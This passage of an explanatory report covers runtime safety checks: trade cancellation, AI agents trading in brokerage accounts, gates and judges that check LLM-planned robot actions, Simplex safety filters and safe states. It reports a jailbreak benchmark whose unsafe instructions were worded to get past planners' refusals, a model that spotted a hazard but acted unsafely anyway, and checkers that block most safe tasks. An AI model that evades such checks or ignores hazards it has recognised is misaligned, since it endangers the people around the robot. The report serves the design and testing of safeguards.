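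Price bands do little to stop errors in quantity. A faulty program can buy a thousand times too many shares at ordinary prices, and if it pushes the price up slowly, the band moves up too.

### Who can cancel a trade

The exchange where a trade took place can cancel it if the price was clearly erroneous. One of the firms involved normally has to request this within 30 minutes. An exchange official then compares the price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the error. The firms can appeal the decision to a panel. Under the thresholds that the exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of May 2010, the price of a single stock in normal hours must differ from the reference price by at least 10% if the reference is $25 or less, 5% if it is above $25 and up to $50, and 3% if it is above $50. The exchanges cancelled every Anadarko trade at or below $87.56, about 3% under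 the price before the fall.

The exchanges set the thresholds in advance because traders need to know which trades will stand. They had no such threshold for an event the size of the flash crash, and decided afterwards to cancel trades at least 60% away from pre-crash prices. A trader who had bought shares at 59% below the pre-crash price therefore kept them, but would have lost them at 61% below.

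Cancellation can also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 Anadarko shares at $60 during the collapse and sells them at $89 once the price recovers. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, because $89 is above the cut-off. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at about $90, which turns an apparent profit of $29,000 into a loss of about $1,000.

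If a trade stands, the firm that made the error bears the loss and the other side keeps any gain. Most of Knight's trades stood. When an event affects more than 20 stocks, the price threshold for cancelling trades rises to 30%, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had mostly traded the wrong quantity at believable prices, an error the cancellation rules do not cover.

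| Control | Who acts | What triggers it | What happens to completed trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before the order | The broker's software | A limit on credit, capital, price, size or repetition | There are none from a blocked order |
| Kill switch | The firm or the exchange | A person's decision or an exposure limit | They stand |
| Price band and pause | The exchanges' software | A price too far from the recent average | They stand |
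| Cancellation | An exchange official | A request in time and a large enough price error | The exchange cancels those beyond the threshold |

Easy cancellation may have made Merrill Lynch less careful. In just over three years, it filed more than 200 requests to cancel clearly erroneous trades. The firm could have used the errors in those requests to set better limits. The exchanges have since limited cancellation. Under a 2022 revision, they no longer review most trades made within the price bands during normal hours, because the bands should already have prevented the worst prices.

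### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Since May 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood have been able to connect AI agents from other companies to an account. The agents can buy and sell shares without the customer's approval of each trade, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that an agent can use only the money that the customer deposits in a separate account. This cap limits the loss from an error that the customer misses. Customers can also disable an agent instantly, and Robinhood previews orders "when appropriate" (Robinhood, 2026).

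Robinhood classifies the agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Rule 15c3-5 still requires checks on their orders, because it applies to whichever broker sends an order to the exchange, regardless of who or what wrote it. But those checks exist to protect the broker and the market. If a customer asks for shares in one company and the agent buys $2,000 of another with a similar name, the order passes because it is small and sensibly priced, and the exchange would not cancel it afterwards.

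A filled order is final, but the customer can sell the shares. If the price has fallen by half a percent in the meantime, the customer loses $10. For a small holding in a large company, selling quickly undoes nearly all of the mistake. Knight could not undo its trades as cheaply because its positions were large enough to move prices. Options can lose most of their value in a day, so an agent that trades them needs a much smaller limit.

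In June 2026 a group of Democrats in Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC to explain by 31 July how it would oversee these products. Finder reports that one of their worries is that many agents trained on similar data could make the same trade at once. A broker's checks cannot catch this if each order is harmless on its own, so the price bands and market-wide halts would have to deal with it. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

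*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the practices suggested by FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. The advice is not binding and appears to concern agents that brokers use in their own work, but it contrasts sharply with what several brokers now sell to their customers.

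### What other agents can borrow

Trading is unusually easy to check. Every order has a stock, a direction, a quantity and often a price, and software can compare all of these with the current market in a fraction of a millisecond. A firm can also calculate its losses continuously. Payments are the next easiest to check because they have an amount and a recipient, but no market price shows whether an invoice is too high. Software has even less to measure when an agent answers customers' emails. Exchanges can also cancel a trade for both sides because they have authority over both, but nobody has similar authority over an email and its recipient.

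The check that Knight lacked does not require a market price, though. If a manager asks an agent to notify 40 customers of a delay, a gate at the mail server can count outgoing messages and block the forty-first. This would work even if the agent had passed the job to other agents, or had restarted and lost its record of what it had sent. The gate would not detect a wrong delivery date, even if all 40 messages contained it.

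## Checking a robot's plan before it moves

A robot has only an estimate of what is in the room, built from its cameras and stored records, whereas a mail server has an exact count of the messages it has sent. A gate that checks the robot's plan usually has to rely on the same estimate.

### From an instruction to a list of actions

Many robots now use a language model as a planner. *SHRIMP* (2026) describes a system in which the model receives the robot's configuration, the available movements, the position of every object and the user's request in ordinary language, and returns a sequence of movements. Software then calculates where the robot and the objects should be after each step, and corrects some faults itself. For example, if the gripper would stop too far from a cup to grasp it, the software substitutes the position from the object tracker.

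Planners often work in units larger than single movements. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) give their simulated robot nine skills, such as walking to an object, grabbing it and switching it on. On a physical robot, separate control software turns each skill into motor commands.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks on the instruction before planning starts, on the finished plan, and on each action just before the robot carries it out. An early check can stop a bad request before the planner spends any time on it. A later check has more detail to work with, but by then the robot may have done part of the task and, for example, left a fridge open. The section on safety filters covers checks on motor commands.

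### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put a pan on the hob, and the hob is already on. The planner might produce four steps:

1. Walk to the pan.
2. Grab the pan.
3. Walk to the hob.
4. Put the pan on the hob.

A precondition is something that must be true before an action can run. For step 4, the robot must be holding the pan and standing at the hob. A postcondition is something that should be true afterwards. After step 4, the pan should be on the hob and the gripper should be empty. A checker can work through the plan without moving the robot, updating a list of facts after each step and comparing it with the next step's preconditions. If the planner had left out step 2, the checker would reject step 4, because the robot would not be holding the pan.

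The plan above passes because none of these preconditions involves heat. An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout the task, such as "no empty pan stands on a hob that is on". If the pan is empty, step 4 breaks this invariant even though the robot can carry it out. *SLoSa* (2026) calls an unmet precondition a precondition violation and a broken invariant a safety violation. Its checker looks for safety violations only in plans that could run from start to finish.

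Finding a violation does not settle how to repair it. Turning the hob off and filling the pan with water would both satisfy the invariant, but only filling the pan lets the robot go on to cook the pasta the user wants.

### SafeGate's six stages

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, which checks the command, the plan and the actions in turn. With the pan as an illustration, it works like this:

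1. Hazard analysis. A language model reads the command, a description of the room, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It looks for four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential) at three levels (the task, the room and the person). Consequential hazards are dangers that remain after the robot has finished. For the pan, the model might list a fire hazard and note that nobody has said whether the pan is empty.
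2. Matching. SafeGate links each hazard to a template from a library that people have written, based on an international safety standard for personal care robots. The template contains conditions that prevent the hazard.
3. Decision. Fixed rules reject the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. They defer it, with a question to the user, if a critical fact is missing. They also defer it if a hazard has no template, and the user then has to add one. Otherwise, they accept the command.
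4. Contract. SafeGate combines the templates into a contract for this task. The contract contains invariants, guards (preconditions for particular actions) and abort conditions. A guard might require the hob to be off before the robot puts the pan down, and smoke might be an abort condition.
5. Proof. SafeGate works out the state of the room after each planned step. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold together, checks these states against the contract. If the planner cannot repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command.
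6. Monitoring. While the robot works, SafeGate checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt.

In the example, the four-step plan fails at stage 5 because the hob is on, so the planner adds a step to turn it off. If someone turns the hob back on after the proof, stage 6 can still stop the robot, provided its sensors detect the change.

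The rules in stage 3 are deterministic, but a language model supplies the facts they use. If the model identifies a hazard that has no template, SafeGate fails closed. If the model overlooks the hazard, no rule applies and SafeGate accepts the command by default.

### How SafeGate performed

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on about 230 synthetic commands, which experts had labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check plans against formal rules about what must always or eventually be true. All three systems used the model GPT-4o. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own, prompting each to accept, defer or reject the commands.

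| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate did best on the clear cases. It made no errors on the 100 unsafe commands, though by the earlier calculation its true error rate could still be almost 3%. Its handling of ambiguous commands is more worrying. It asked for clarification on 13 of about 46, far fewer than the same language model did on its own. Obi and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning resolved some of the others, but they do not report how many of those SafeGate accepted, or whether it was right to accept them.

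In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, while RoboGuard accepted 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

The evidence is thinnest for stages 4 to 6. Obi and colleagues tried them on a real robot and judged the monitoring useful, but they don't report how many violations it caught or missed. Their figures therefore support using SafeGate to filter commands much more than using it to prove plans safe.

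### SAGE and its 206 blocked actions

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler gate, about 250 lines of Python that use no language model. It keeps track of where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. The robot must have found an object and have an empty gripper before picking it up, and must have opened a container before putting anything into it. If a plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge, the gate blocks that step and gives the reason, and the language model rewrites only the rest of that part of the task. Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds.

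Across four models and 38 simulated household tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions that violated preconditions. Bui and colleagues call these actions unsafe, but the rules mostly concern whether an action is possible. A robot that reaches into a closed fridge may damage the door, while one that grabs at an object it has not found may just close its gripper on air. Nobody knows how many of the 206 blocked actions would have caused harm.

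The gate helped most when the planner wrote its whole plan in one attempt, raising the share of steps the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. Three planners that already used more structured methods gained 1.6 to 8.1 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant.

Bui and colleagues also ran SAGE with and without its gate on 305 tasks from another group's benchmark. The gate removed redundant steps for every model. It raised the share of plans that could run by 3.6 and 3.7 points for two small models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one. It did not change how often plans achieved the right goal. That makes sense, because a gate that checks whether the fridge is open cannot detect that the plan fetches a potato when the user asked for a carrot.

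In a separate comparison, two human raters judged that the full SAGE system completed 53% of a sample of tasks, against 40% for the one-attempt planner. One rater was an author, and the full system also includes a memory of past plans and a method for dividing up tasks, so the gate may not explain the difference.

The rules need not be written by hand. A program recovered 14 of the 16 rules from records of which actions succeeded in the simulator. This could make the gate easy to move to another robot, but the program can learn only from failures that the simulator registers. If a simulated robot can put an empty pan on a hot hob without an error, the program will not learn a rule against it.

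### Correct proofs about the wrong room

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof covers only the rules and facts given to the checker. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot safety, that a plan can pass verification while relying on an incomplete description or outdated perception. *SafeInferCom* (2026) acknowledges that its own guarantee doesn't cover omissions from the task model or failures of perception.

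Formal rules written by a language model can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning, as Dantas and colleagues warn. Taheri and colleagues found examples when they tested RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write rules for each scene. One instruction involved moving a carbon monoxide detector off its power outlet. The rules forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, which would also disable it. Another instruction would have left an oven running with its door open, and the plan passed because the language model had written a rule against turning the oven off. Every harmful plan that RoboGuard accepted in these tests could be traced to a mistake in the rules.

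People can write the rules instead, but *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that this is impractical in cluttered homes, where objects can interact in too many ways. A plan can also satisfy a correct rule only because the rule's condition never occurs in the checker's model, which Kim and colleagues call vacuous satisfaction. For example, if the model of the kitchen never includes smoke, every plan satisfies the rule "If the pan smokes, turn off the hob".

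An outdated picture of the room causes a different kind of error. If someone has turned the hob on in the last ten minutes but the robot's record still shows it as off, the solver will correctly prove from that record that the guard holds, and the robot will put the pan on a hot hob. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that a plan based on an obsolete scene can involve the wrong location even when the planner has understood the instruction. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, list the integrity of the robot's picture of its surroundings among the comparatively neglected topics in robot security.

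The robot's own actions can make the record wrong too. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system that checks the preconditions and the route before each action, but then records its model's predicted effects without verifying them. If a pan slipped from the gripper, the record would still show the robot holding it.

### Looking again before acting

One approach, used by the system in *ETA* (2026), is to carry out one action that changes the world, then require a new observation before any action that depends on the result. The system stops if observation keeps failing.

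*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reserves the strictest checks for irreversible actions, because constant measuring takes time. Two of its simulated lunar rover's actions are irreversible. Removing a module from a powered unit ruins the connector, and cargo locks into place when the rover hands it over. The rover's software treats each fact as true, false or unknown. It allows a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false, but allows an irreversible one only if measurements have shown every precondition to be true. Inventory records and the language model's statements do not count as measurements. If a fact is unknown, the software chooses the quickest measurements that will settle it.

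With accurate sensors, this method led to no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials, including trials in which every inventory record was wrong. A method that allowed irreversible actions while facts were still unknown led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. Huang and colleagues also ran the complete simulated rover 58 times with a language model as planner. The model proposed 19 irreversible actions too early, and the researchers inserted four more. The software held back all 23, and in most cases reading a label, which took 5.7 seconds, settled the unknown facts.

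In these trials, requiring proof before every action, even reversible ones, was slower than the selective method and no safer. The median run took 1.5 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times for the selective method. The rover also sometimes got stuck, because it needed an empty gripper to read a label but could not put down what it was holding until it had confirmed that the shelf was free.

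The guarantee assumes that the sensors are right and that nothing changes between the measurement and the action. The system tolerated some sensor error, with no hazardous actions when up to 2% of readings were wrong and two in 1,000 trials when 5% were. The second assumption is more likely to hold in an empty lunar base than in a kitchen, where a child can turn on the hob just after the robot has looked, and the robot has no equivalent of a database lock to prevent it.

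Fresh sensing also doesn't help when a rule is missing. The robot will check the hob before putting down the pan only if someone has listed the state of the hob as a precondition.

### Separate judges and harmless steps that combine

Another model might detect a danger that the rules do not cover. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests robot models in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one example, GPT-6 Astra identified a risk but did not act safely when it controlled the robot. Asking a model directly whether a plan is dangerous may therefore reveal risks that it does not take into account while planning.

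Taheri and colleagues built RuleGraph around such a judge. It turns six general principles, such as never creating a hazardous condition, into rules for the objects in the room. It then splits the instruction into parts, and the judge decides which are legitimate. The judge also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as "turn on the hob" and "put the tea towel on the hob". It removes the fewest parts needed to break the combination, or all of them if it cannot identify those parts.

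For the remaining parts, the planner writes a separate plan for each relevant rule, and the judge checks it against that rule. RuleGraph then merges the plans in pairs, with a new check each time, until one plan satisfies every rule. Like Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents, the judge never sees the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe.

On 97 long instructions, most of which mixed legitimate requests with a hazardous one, no RuleGraph plan contained the hazard. RuleGraph handled 83.5% of the instructions correctly, which usually meant completing every legitimate part and nothing else. RoboGuard let the hazard through in 9.3% of them and handled 16.5% correctly, partly because it accepts or rejects an instruction as a whole. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a harmless set. When Taheri and colleagues replaced RuleGraph's separate checks with a single check of all the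 rules, it let hazards through in 2.1% of cases and handled 67.0% correctly.

This is fairly good evidence for dividing up the judge's work. The evidence for checking combinations is weaker, because Taheri and colleagues did not test that part separately. SafeGate blocked all ten simulated tasks in which the danger came from a combination, but the test included no harmless combinations, so it is unclear whether SafeGate would block those too.

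The judge is also not fully independent of the planner. Both were GPT-4o, so they could share a blind spot, and both used the same written description of the room. If that description wrongly says the hob is off, neither can detect the error. Giving the judge a camera image may not fix this, since adding images made two checkers worse when Wang and colleagues tried it. One of them, which checked finished plans, let through 66% of harmful instructions with the image and 44% without it. The researchers suggest that the ordinary household objects in the picture may have outweighed the warning signs in the text.

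Wang and colleagues compared six checkers on 300 safe and 300 unsafe household tasks, with the unsafe instructions worded to get past the planner's own refusals. Without a checker, 47.7% of the unsafe instructions ended in simulated harm. The strictest checker, RoboSafe, which uses a language model to examine every action, reduced that share to 5.8%. With RoboSafe, runs on safe tasks took about 4.5 times as long. It also blocked 91% of the safe tasks, so an owner would probably switch it off. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules at the same point, blocked only 3.4% of safe tasks and added almost no delay, but 35.6% of the unsafe instructions still ended in harm.

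## Safety filters and safe states while a robot is moving

A robot with a sound plan for carrying a pan to the hob can still hit someone who steps into its path. The plan leaves the exact movements to the robot's control software, which sends new commands to the motors many times a second. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested one such robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. It receives a command every 50 milliseconds, so at its top speed of 1.5 m/s it travels 7.5 cm between commands.

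Any of those commands could cause a collision, so each one needs authorisation from a gate called a safety filter. A payment gate can usually just block a payment, but a robot that receives no new command may keep rolling. A safety filter therefore has to replace an unsafe command with a safer one.

### How far a robot travels during a check

If a robot moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is

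d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², travels 0.3 m before the brakes act and 0.375 m while they slow it down, so it needs 0.675 m to stop.

Any delay in the check adds to this distance. The 53 milliseconds that Uchibeke's gate took would add 0.08 m. A person who took five seconds to decide would add 7.5 m. The robot could stand still while it waited, but ten seconds of movement requires 200 commands, and approving them at five seconds each would take about 17 minutes. People can therefore approve a robot's plan, route or speed limit, but not its individual motions.

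Old sensor data has the same effect as a slow check. If the latest camera image is 0.2 seconds old, the robot is 0.3 m closer to the wall than the image shows. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that too much delay in perception can invalidate a safety guarantee, and that a guarantee proved for continuous control does not automatically hold when commands go out at intervals.

### The Simplex design

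Engineers can rarely prove that a neural network will always steer safely. The Simplex design lets them use one anyway. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts:

- The main controller is capable but unverified. It may be a neural network or a person.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and only has to keep the machine safe.
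- The monitor predicts whether the main controller's next command would lead to danger.
- The switch sends the machine either the main controller's command or the backup's.

Their leading example is Auto GCAS, a system that stops F-16 fighter jets from flying into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor saw the danger from another aircraft but could only tell the student over the radio to recover, and did so three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

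Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give the switching rule:

- If the predicted next state is in the safe set, send the desired command.
- Otherwise, send the backup command.

The safe set contains the states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

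Suppose the robot with the 0.675 m stopping distance is heading for a wall at 1.5 m/s, and its main controller keeps commanding the same speed. When the wall is 0.80 m away, the monitor predicts a gap of 0.725 m after the next command, which is enough room to stop, so the command passes. At 0.725 m, the predicted gap is 0.65 m, which is too short. The switch sends the braking command at once, and the robot stops 5 cm from the wall. A monitor that checked only whether the next command would cause a collision would have let the robot continue at full speed until it was a few centimetres from the wall.

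The rule works no matter how bad the main controller is. If the robot starts in the safe set, every command that passes the check keeps it there, and so does every backup command. Engineers can therefore retrain the neural network without verifying the whole system again, as long as the robot's brakes and the monitor's model of them stay the same.

A safety filter can use a safe set calculated in advance, as with the formula for stopping distance. Calculating it is harder for complex machines, because some standard methods need computing power that grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the machine's state. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the backup before each command. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) points out that when the backup is braking, the simulation must cover more than the time needed to stop. The paper's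 example robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake, so its simulation has to cover at least 14 commands.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex switches controllers abruptly. A car that could only brake at full force would be unpleasant to ride in, and repeated switching can wear out motors. Another type of filter looks for the safe command closest to the main controller's command.

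To do this, it keeps track of a margin. For the robot and the wall, the margin h can be the gap minus the braking distance, leaving reaction time aside:

h = gap − v²/(2a)

A common rule limits how fast the margin may shrink. If it may shrink by at most twice its current size per second, the robot's acceleration u must satisfy

u ≤ a·(2h/v − 1)

At 1.5 m/s, with braking of 3 m/s², this gives the following limits:

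| Gap to the wall | Margin, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.625 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.125 m | 0.75 m | 0 (constant speed) |
| 0.75 m | 0.375 m | −1.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0.375 m | 0 | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

A command to keep a constant speed passes unchanged until the gap falls to 1.125 m. The filter then brakes gently, and harder if the margin keeps shrinking. If reaction time is again ignored, Simplex would let the robot continue until the gap is 0.375 m and then brake fully. The gentler filter has to intervene earlier, but it can leave other parts of the command, such as steering, unchanged.

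Hobbs and colleagues describe a good use for a safety filter in the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload code to control a group of small robots. Staff cannot verify every program, so the filter prevents collisions while keeping each experiment close to what its author wrote.

Hobbs and colleagues present these filters as a way to stop rapid switching, but Jäger and colleagues object that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, causing the same wear on the motors. Noisy sensors may explain this disagreement. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem before every command, and for some machines it is hard to guarantee that it will finish in time.

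### Filters that intervene too soon

Many filters are overcautious because they intervene when the backup manoeuvre would be unsafe, even if the main controller's course is safe. For example, if a robot is approaching a corner and about to turn left, the turn may avoid the wall, but the filter takes over because its backup, braking in a straight line, would no longer stop the robot in time.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a backup. One of them, model predictive shielding, tests only whether the robot could switch to the backup after the next command. Another, gatekeeper, also tests later switching times, so it never intervenes in a state where model predictive shielding would not. For example, it could let the robot make the turn and plan to brake in the corridor beyond. But the robot may have no working backup halfway through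 the turn. Its safety then depends on the main controller behaving as predicted, which is risky because nobody has verified that controller.

People may switch off a filter that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably get it switched off. The system's requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

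### Checking the backup's plan at run time

The original Simplex design needs a verified backup, which can be almost as hard to build as a verified main controller. In a crowded airspace, for example, a safe escape route depends on where everyone else is going. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. Their system checks each of the backup's plans just before it might be needed:

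1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and ends in something the machine can safely do forever, such as standing still.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it in place of the previous one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous plan.
4. The module sends the next command from the stored plan.

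Mehmood and colleagues prove that both controllers can be wrong without causing a collision, as long as the machine starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that the main controller stays in charge throughout if its commands always leave a way out, the backup always finds it, and the module accepts every safe plan.

The first tests of the design used simulated robots crossing a circle. With seven robots, the backup at one point produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, but all the robots reached their targets. No two came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. In the seven-robot case, a check that allowed for uncertain measurements or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds or less.

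The second test used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks from a collision avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. The F-16s had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
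| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft stay closer to their direct routes. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

A margin of half a foot is convincing only in a simulation where the module's model of the aircraft is exact. The checks could also be too slow. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The system chose new commands every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe in the meantime, but the main controller would lose control whenever a check ran late.

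### Choosing among several backups

Jäger and colleagues verify their backups in advance but use more than one. Their robot has to stay within 1 m of a path. One backup drives at 1.0 m/s and can recover from more positions, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The main controller may continue as long as either backup could rescue the robot. During a rescue, the slower backup can hand over to the faster one once the robot reaches a position the faster one can recover from.

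In an idealised simulation, the main controller was made to steer the wrong way for three seconds. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, even though the monitor looked only one command ahead. With both backups available, the main controller could drift an average of 0.44 m from the path before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when only one backup was available.

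On the real robot, looking one command ahead failed in every configuration, and the robot strayed between 5 and 11 m from the path. The model behind the proof omitted effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking ten commands ahead kept the robot within the limit with either backup alone, but not always with both, because the monitor sometimes chose the faster backup when the robot could not recover with it. Only a look-ahead of 15 commands, or 0.75 seconds, worked in every configuration.

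The researchers found this number by experiment, so the original proof no longer supports it. Another floor or a heavier load might require a different number. The check was fast enough, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

### Safe driving towards the wrong place

A filter that prevents collisions can let a delivery van drive safely past its only charging point. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) therefore extends the safe set to the whole mission. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car could no longer visit its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal with its remaining fuel. Checks on a plan test similar conditions before the robot starts, but this monitor repeats the test as traffic and fuel change.

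In 108 simulated drives with faulty high-level commands, the car completed 73% of its missions with this monitor and 44% with an ordinary Simplex filter. The ordinary filter did no better than no filter and detected none of the mission faults.

In all 30 remaining failures, the mission monitor triggered the fallback, which kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, but this was not enough. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving safety limit. A better backup, such as one that could plan a new route, would therefore have helped more than better detection.

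### When stopping is dangerous

For a slow robot in a warehouse, standing still is usually a safe state. Other machines need something else:

| Machine | Why stopping at once may be dangerous | Possible safe state | What could prevent it or cut it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a junction | It blocks other traffic | Parked off the road | A blocked route or faulty steering |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | It needs forward speed to stay in the air | Circling at a safe height | Running out of fuel |
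| Drone | It falls if its motors stop | Landed at an emergency site | A flat battery |
| Surgical robot | The patient still breathes and moves against a rigid instrument | Holding the instrument gently until a surgeon takes over | No surgeon free to take over |

The surgical robot is probably the hardest of these. Freezing could tear tissue, letting go could drop the instrument, and pulling it out could cause bleeding. The safe state depends on what the instrument is doing, and may be different for cutting than for holding a camera.

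Engineers of self-driving cars call the safe state a minimal risk condition. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) reviewed public incidents in which stopped cars obstructed traffic and emergency services, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. They conclude that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but is not enough to make a car safe on a public road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that stops without assessing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

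How safely a car can stop depends greatly on where it stops. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because other traffic is moving much faster, while the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Stopping on a city street falls in between. But a faulty car that tries to reach the shoulder could swerve into an even more dangerous position.

A designer can compare such options by adding the risk of reaching each stopping place and the risk of waiting there for help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1% chance of being hit each minute, and a car on the shoulder 0.1%. Driving to the shoulder with a faulty sensor carries a 2% risk. If help takes 20 minutes, the total risk is about 18% in the lane and 4% on the shoulder. Staying in the lane would be safer only if help came within about two minutes. If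 the steering had failed and driving to the shoulder carried a 30% risk, staying in the lane for the 20 minutes would be safer.

The safe state may also change during a task. Auto GCAS does not pull up during a landing, when the aircraft has to approach the ground, or during mid-air refuelling, when a sudden climb could endanger both aircraft. Safety rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by crossing into a forbidden zone. Designers have to rank such rules beforehand because nobody has time to do it in flight.

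### When no safe command is left

A filter can only choose among the commands the machine can carry out. Suppose a child steps out 0.5 m in front of the robot travelling at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 0.675 m to stop. It covers 0.3 m before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 0.2 m and hits the child at about 1 m/s. If it cannot steer around the child either, every available command ends in a collision. Braking reduces the injury, and some research deals with choosing the least damaging command, but the filter can no longer guarantee safety.

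Overestimating the braking rate can have the same result. If a wet floor halves the rate to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.05 m to stop. A filter still set for a dry floor would trigger the brakes 0.675 m from a wall, and the robot would hit it at about 1.1 m/s.

The filter has to act earlier, while the robot can still stop in time. If someone could step out from behind a corner, the filter can treat the hidden space as occupied and slow the robot to 1.2 m/s by the time it is 0.5 m away. At that speed, the robot can stop in just under 0.5 m. It will pass most corners more slowly than necessary, because usually nobody is there.

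## Physical rollback: robots that reverse or repair their own steps

A robot can avoid hitting people and still jam a peg against the edge of its hole or drop a screw. A person would usually back up a few steps and try again, and engineers have programmed robots to do the same. The backup controller in a safety filter only has to keep the machine safe, but a recovery routine is also meant to finish the task.

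### Running a robot program backwards

Suppose a robot arm is holding a peg and runs four commands:

1. Move to a point above the hole.
2. Lower the peg into the hole.
3. Open the gripper.
4. Rise to the point above the hole.

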